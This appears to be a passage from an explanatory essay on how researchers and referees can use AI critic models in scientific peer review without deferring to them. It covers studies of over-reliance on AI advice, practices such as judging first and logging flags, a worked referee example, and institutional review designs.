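McAleese and colleagues warned that bugs invented by AI critics could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, and later fact-checking experiments found that wrong AI explanations do this. McAleese and colleagues also found that critics which catch more errors tend to invent more, and conference participants later reported the same pattern in AI reviews. Both concerns held up even though the work, readers and models had changed, so critic research deserves to be taken seriously as a source of warnings.

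The more hopeful results of critic-model research have carried over to science less reliably, as the Replication Games show. McAleese and colleagues also suggested that a single critique might be much weaker than a longer exchange such as debate, but the experiment on coding and logic problems did not support this.

Critic research provides little evidence about authors, who decide for themselves what to do with criticism of their own work. It also measured how well critics catch bugs without testing whether their help produces better models. McAleese and colleagues explain that the ideal test would train one model with the critic's help and another without it, then compare the programs the two models write. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. Inferring from a critic's recall that it makes science more correct requires the same assumption,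 although comparing papers revised with and without the critic would cost far less than training two models.

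## How can researchers use AI criticism without deferring to it?

Researchers can avoid deferring to an AI critic by checking its criticisms, but checking takes time and people often skip it. Six practices can make checking quicker or make it harder to skip. Experiments have tested some of these practices, mostly on people who were not judging research. The others are proposals.

### Ask for checkable flags

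A researcher can require the AI critic to support each error it reports with evidence she can check. For a theorem this is a counterexample, for code an input on which the program fails, and for a statistic the recomputed number with the full calculation. She then checks this evidence herself, because critics can invent counterexamples.

An AI critic should show all its working. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which an AI's explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites work in which seeing part of an AI's solution made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but seeing the whole solution worked better.

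Requiring a counterexample for every criticism lowers recall, because many real faults have none. The critic should list concerns without counterexamples separately, so the researcher can use them to decide where to look.

### Judge the work first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the three forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

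| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72% without it). The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. People also tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system most.

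People who first judge correctly on their own may still change their minds after seeing wrong advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge fictional defendants from witness statements. In the case where the AI contradicted the witnesses, 66% of those who judged before seeing its advice were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first. After the first group saw the advice and could confirm or change their judgments, only 43% were right, not significantly more than the other group's 34% at the same step.

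Tests with language models are no more encouraging about judging a case before consulting the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Scores before any AI help averaged 75%. But the AI scored 87% alone, so the doctors had little bad advice to resist.

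Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, planted errors in some of the plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for writing tasks. They prompted people to question a plan's assumptions, to imagine one of its steps changing, or to do both. None of these prompts significantly reduced over-reliance compared with no prompt. The abstract recommends questioning assumptions, but that prompt did significantly better only than the prompt to imagine a change. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, it was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three cognitive forcing methods also failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

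Judging the paper first is still worthwhile, because the researcher searches all of it before the critic's comments can draw her attention to particular passages. She also has notes to compare with the critic's report. This adds little work for a referee, who has to read the paper anyway. An author can list the steps she trusts least and recheck them before opening the report.

A researcher should also avoid showing the critic her own notes. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

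### Ask for evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues found that evidence alone helped fact-checkers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims, along with the documents behind those verdicts. People most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. The documents were one click away on the same page, whereas in an earlier study that the team cites, people followed links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. An AI critic should therefore quote the relevant passages next to each flag.

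The wording of an AI's advice can also affect whether people defer to it. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. A biased AI suggested the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Both groups' decisions became biased when the AI recommended calling the police, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence.

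An AI critic could write "page 4 gives 120 patients, but the rows of the table add up to 112" instead of "the sample size is wrong and the paper needs major revision". But neutral wording also makes people less likely to follow good advice. An unbiased AI's recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.7, while a neutrally worded flag multiplied them by only 1.6.

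### Run several critics, more than once

Running an AI reviewer again, or using a model from another developer, can find errors that a single run misses, but the gain is limited because AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. The overlap was 20.9% between AI reviewers, 5.1% between an AI and a human, and 3.4% between humans. A researcher who already has one AI review will therefore probably learn more from a colleague than from another model.

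The AI's additional points are usually worth reading, since 81.8% of those that no human had raised were correct. But every run adds flags to check, so the researcher should merge duplicates. She should still check the merged flags, because two critics can raise the same false alarm. She can also have a model from a different developer check the flags before she reads them, a form of meta-verification.

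### Plant errors in a familiar paper

A researcher can estimate what share of errors an AI critic catches in her field by planting some in a paper she knows well. She might flip a sign, duplicate some rows of data and delete a control condition, then count how many of the changes the critic reports. This is a proposed routine for individual researchers, though published benchmarks do the same on a larger scale.

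Testing a critic with planted errors gives rough results. If the critic finds 14 of 20 planted errors, its true recall on such errors could be from about 48% to 85%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Still, an afternoon's work can reveal a serious weakness, such as missing every deleted control. The researcher should label the altered copy clearly so that nobody submits it by mistake.

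### Keep a log of flags

Researchers can keep a log to see how often an AI critic has been right. For each flag, they record the critic and its version, the type of error, how long the check took and whether the flag was right, wrong or unresolved. After 40 flags, a researcher might find that 18 of the 20 about mismatched numbers or labels were right, but only 10 of the other 20 were.

Another proposal is that researchers keep checking every serious problem the AI flags, and a random sample of the rest, even when it has a good record. Jones and colleagues' experiment suggests that feedback can teach people to distrust a bad adviser, but can also make them easy to mislead after a run of good advice.

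A researcher's log of AI flags shows what share of them were real, but not how many errors the AI missed, so she should also record any missed errors that she or others find later. Castillo-Ramirez asks other mathematicians to share how many papers they have checked with AI, how many flags they got and how many were real. Pooled answers would give a field a better estimate than one person's log.

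### A referee with eight flags

Suppose a referee is reviewing a paper on whether text messages to parents improve school attendance. The researchers assigned whole schools at random and supplied their data and code. The referee reads the paper first and notes one concern, that the teachers who recorded attendance knew which families got messages. She then runs an AI critic, which the journal allows. It lists eight possible problems, but not the one she noted.

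She scores each flag's severity as 100 if it could overturn the main conclusion, 10 if it affects something smaller and 1 if it is cosmetic. Her log gives the chance that each type of flag is right. She then calculates

priority = chance of being right × severity / minutes to check.

| Flag | Severity | Chance it is right | Minutes to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A merge duplicated some pupils | 100 | 50% | 10 | 5.0 |
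| The abstract and a table give different main effects | 10 | 90% | 2 | 4.5 |
| The standard errors treat pupils in one school as unrelated | 100 | 50% | 20 | 2.5 |
| More pupils dropped out of one group | 100 | 50% | 40 | 1.3 |
| An axis label contradicts its caption | 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| A cited study found something else | 10 | 50% | 10 | 0.5 |
| An appendix table uses the wrong school year | 10 | 50% | 20 | 0.3 |
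| The result may not hold in other countries | 10 | Unknown | No decisive check | None |

The first five checks take 73 minutes. With this formula, a long list of quick, trivial flags could crowd out a slow, serious one, so she should check every flag with a severity of 100 before sending her report, whatever its priority.

The merged file has 6,240 rows for 6,000 pupils, and removing the repeats lowers the effect from 2.4 percentage points to 2.1. The abstract gives the 2.4 figure as 4.2, apparently because someone swapped the digits, and the axis label is also wrong. The AI's flag about standard errors is a false alarm, because the code groups pupils by school. The researcher can't settle the flag about dropouts, because neither the paper nor the data shows who left each group.

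In her report, she gives the authors the row counts and her recalculated effect, and asks them to correct the merge and rerun the later analyses. She also mentions the abstract and the label. She turns the dropout flag into a question: "How many pupils left each group, and did you include them in the analysis?" She adds her own concern about the teachers and leaves out the false alarm. She omits the two flags she hasn't checked, unless she finds another half hour to check them. The last flag is a matter of judgment, and she drops it because the paper makes no claim about other countries.

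She is responsible for everything in the report, including points the AI flagged first, and tells the editor she used AI if the journal's rules require it. If the authors show that a point is wrong, she should withdraw it. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* warns that referees who hide their use of AI may defend its mistakes to protect their authority. It suggests letting authors mark a point as invented and ask for further review.

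### Who answers for a wrong flag?

Institutions can also make deference less likely, or less harmful, through their choice of who sees a flag and who has to judge it.

| Design | Who sees the AI's report | Who judges the flags | Who answers for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private feedback (STOC, ICML) | Authors, and at STOC the organizers | Authors | Authors, for any change they make |
| Labelled review without a score (AAAI-26) | Authors, referees and senior committee members | Referees and committee members | Whoever relies on it, and the conference that issued it |
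| Referee's assistant (Springer Nature and Google DeepMind) | Referees | Referees | The referee who repeats it |
| Public record (proposed) | Everyone | Not specified | Whoever posts or confirms it |

The AAAI-26, Springer Nature and public-record entries in the last column are judgments about where responsibility should lie, because the sources do not assign it explicitly.

**Private feedback** does the least damage when a flag is wrong, since the selection committee never sees it. STOC's *Experimental Program* warned authors that the model might wrongly flag steps that rely on well-known results the paper doesn't state. But authors may use the feedback to fix the obvious mistakes in a weak paper, which makes its deeper problems harder for referees to notice.

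AAAI-26 labeled its AI reviews as such, but authors could not reply to them before the first decision. Biswas and colleagues explain that senior committee members could use the reviews to decide which papers advanced to a second phase, and that authors could reply only in that phase. A mistaken criticism could therefore contribute to a rejection before it was answered. A short reply period before the first decision would fix this, though it would add work for everyone.

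*Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (October 26, 2026) describes a tool, still a prototype, that points referees to parts of a manuscript that may need closer attention. Springer Nature's Saskia Steinacker promises to be "clear about where responsibility remains", but the announcement doesn't explain how, and it includes no test results. The main risk is that referees will read the highlighted parts closely and skim the rest.

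Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public record, linked to each paper, that lists reported mistakes, whether anyone has confirmed them, and whether the authors have fixed them. He argues that it is needed because journals rarely publish corrections and experts often know of errors that nobody has written down. He doesn't specify who would confirm a report. A named person should do so, and possible errors flagged by AI should stay private until they are confirmed, since many readers will treat any public entry as an established error.

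### Checking before accusing

A false alarm in a private report wastes some of an author's time, but a public one can damage her reputation, and a later correction may not reach everyone who saw the accusation. Even if 90% of flags are correct, a list of 100 papers with one flag each would contain about ten false accusations.

Anyone who publishes an alleged error should first check it, or find a specialist who can, and give the authors a chance to respond. The published claim should include the evidence and assert only what the check confirmed. A wrong number, for example, does not prove misconduct. Whoever publishes the claim is responsible for it, even if an AI wrote it. Researchers with too many flags to check can check a random sample and report the estimated error rate without naming any papers. Castillo-Ramirez named only his own paper, even though he had confirmed all five of his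 flags.
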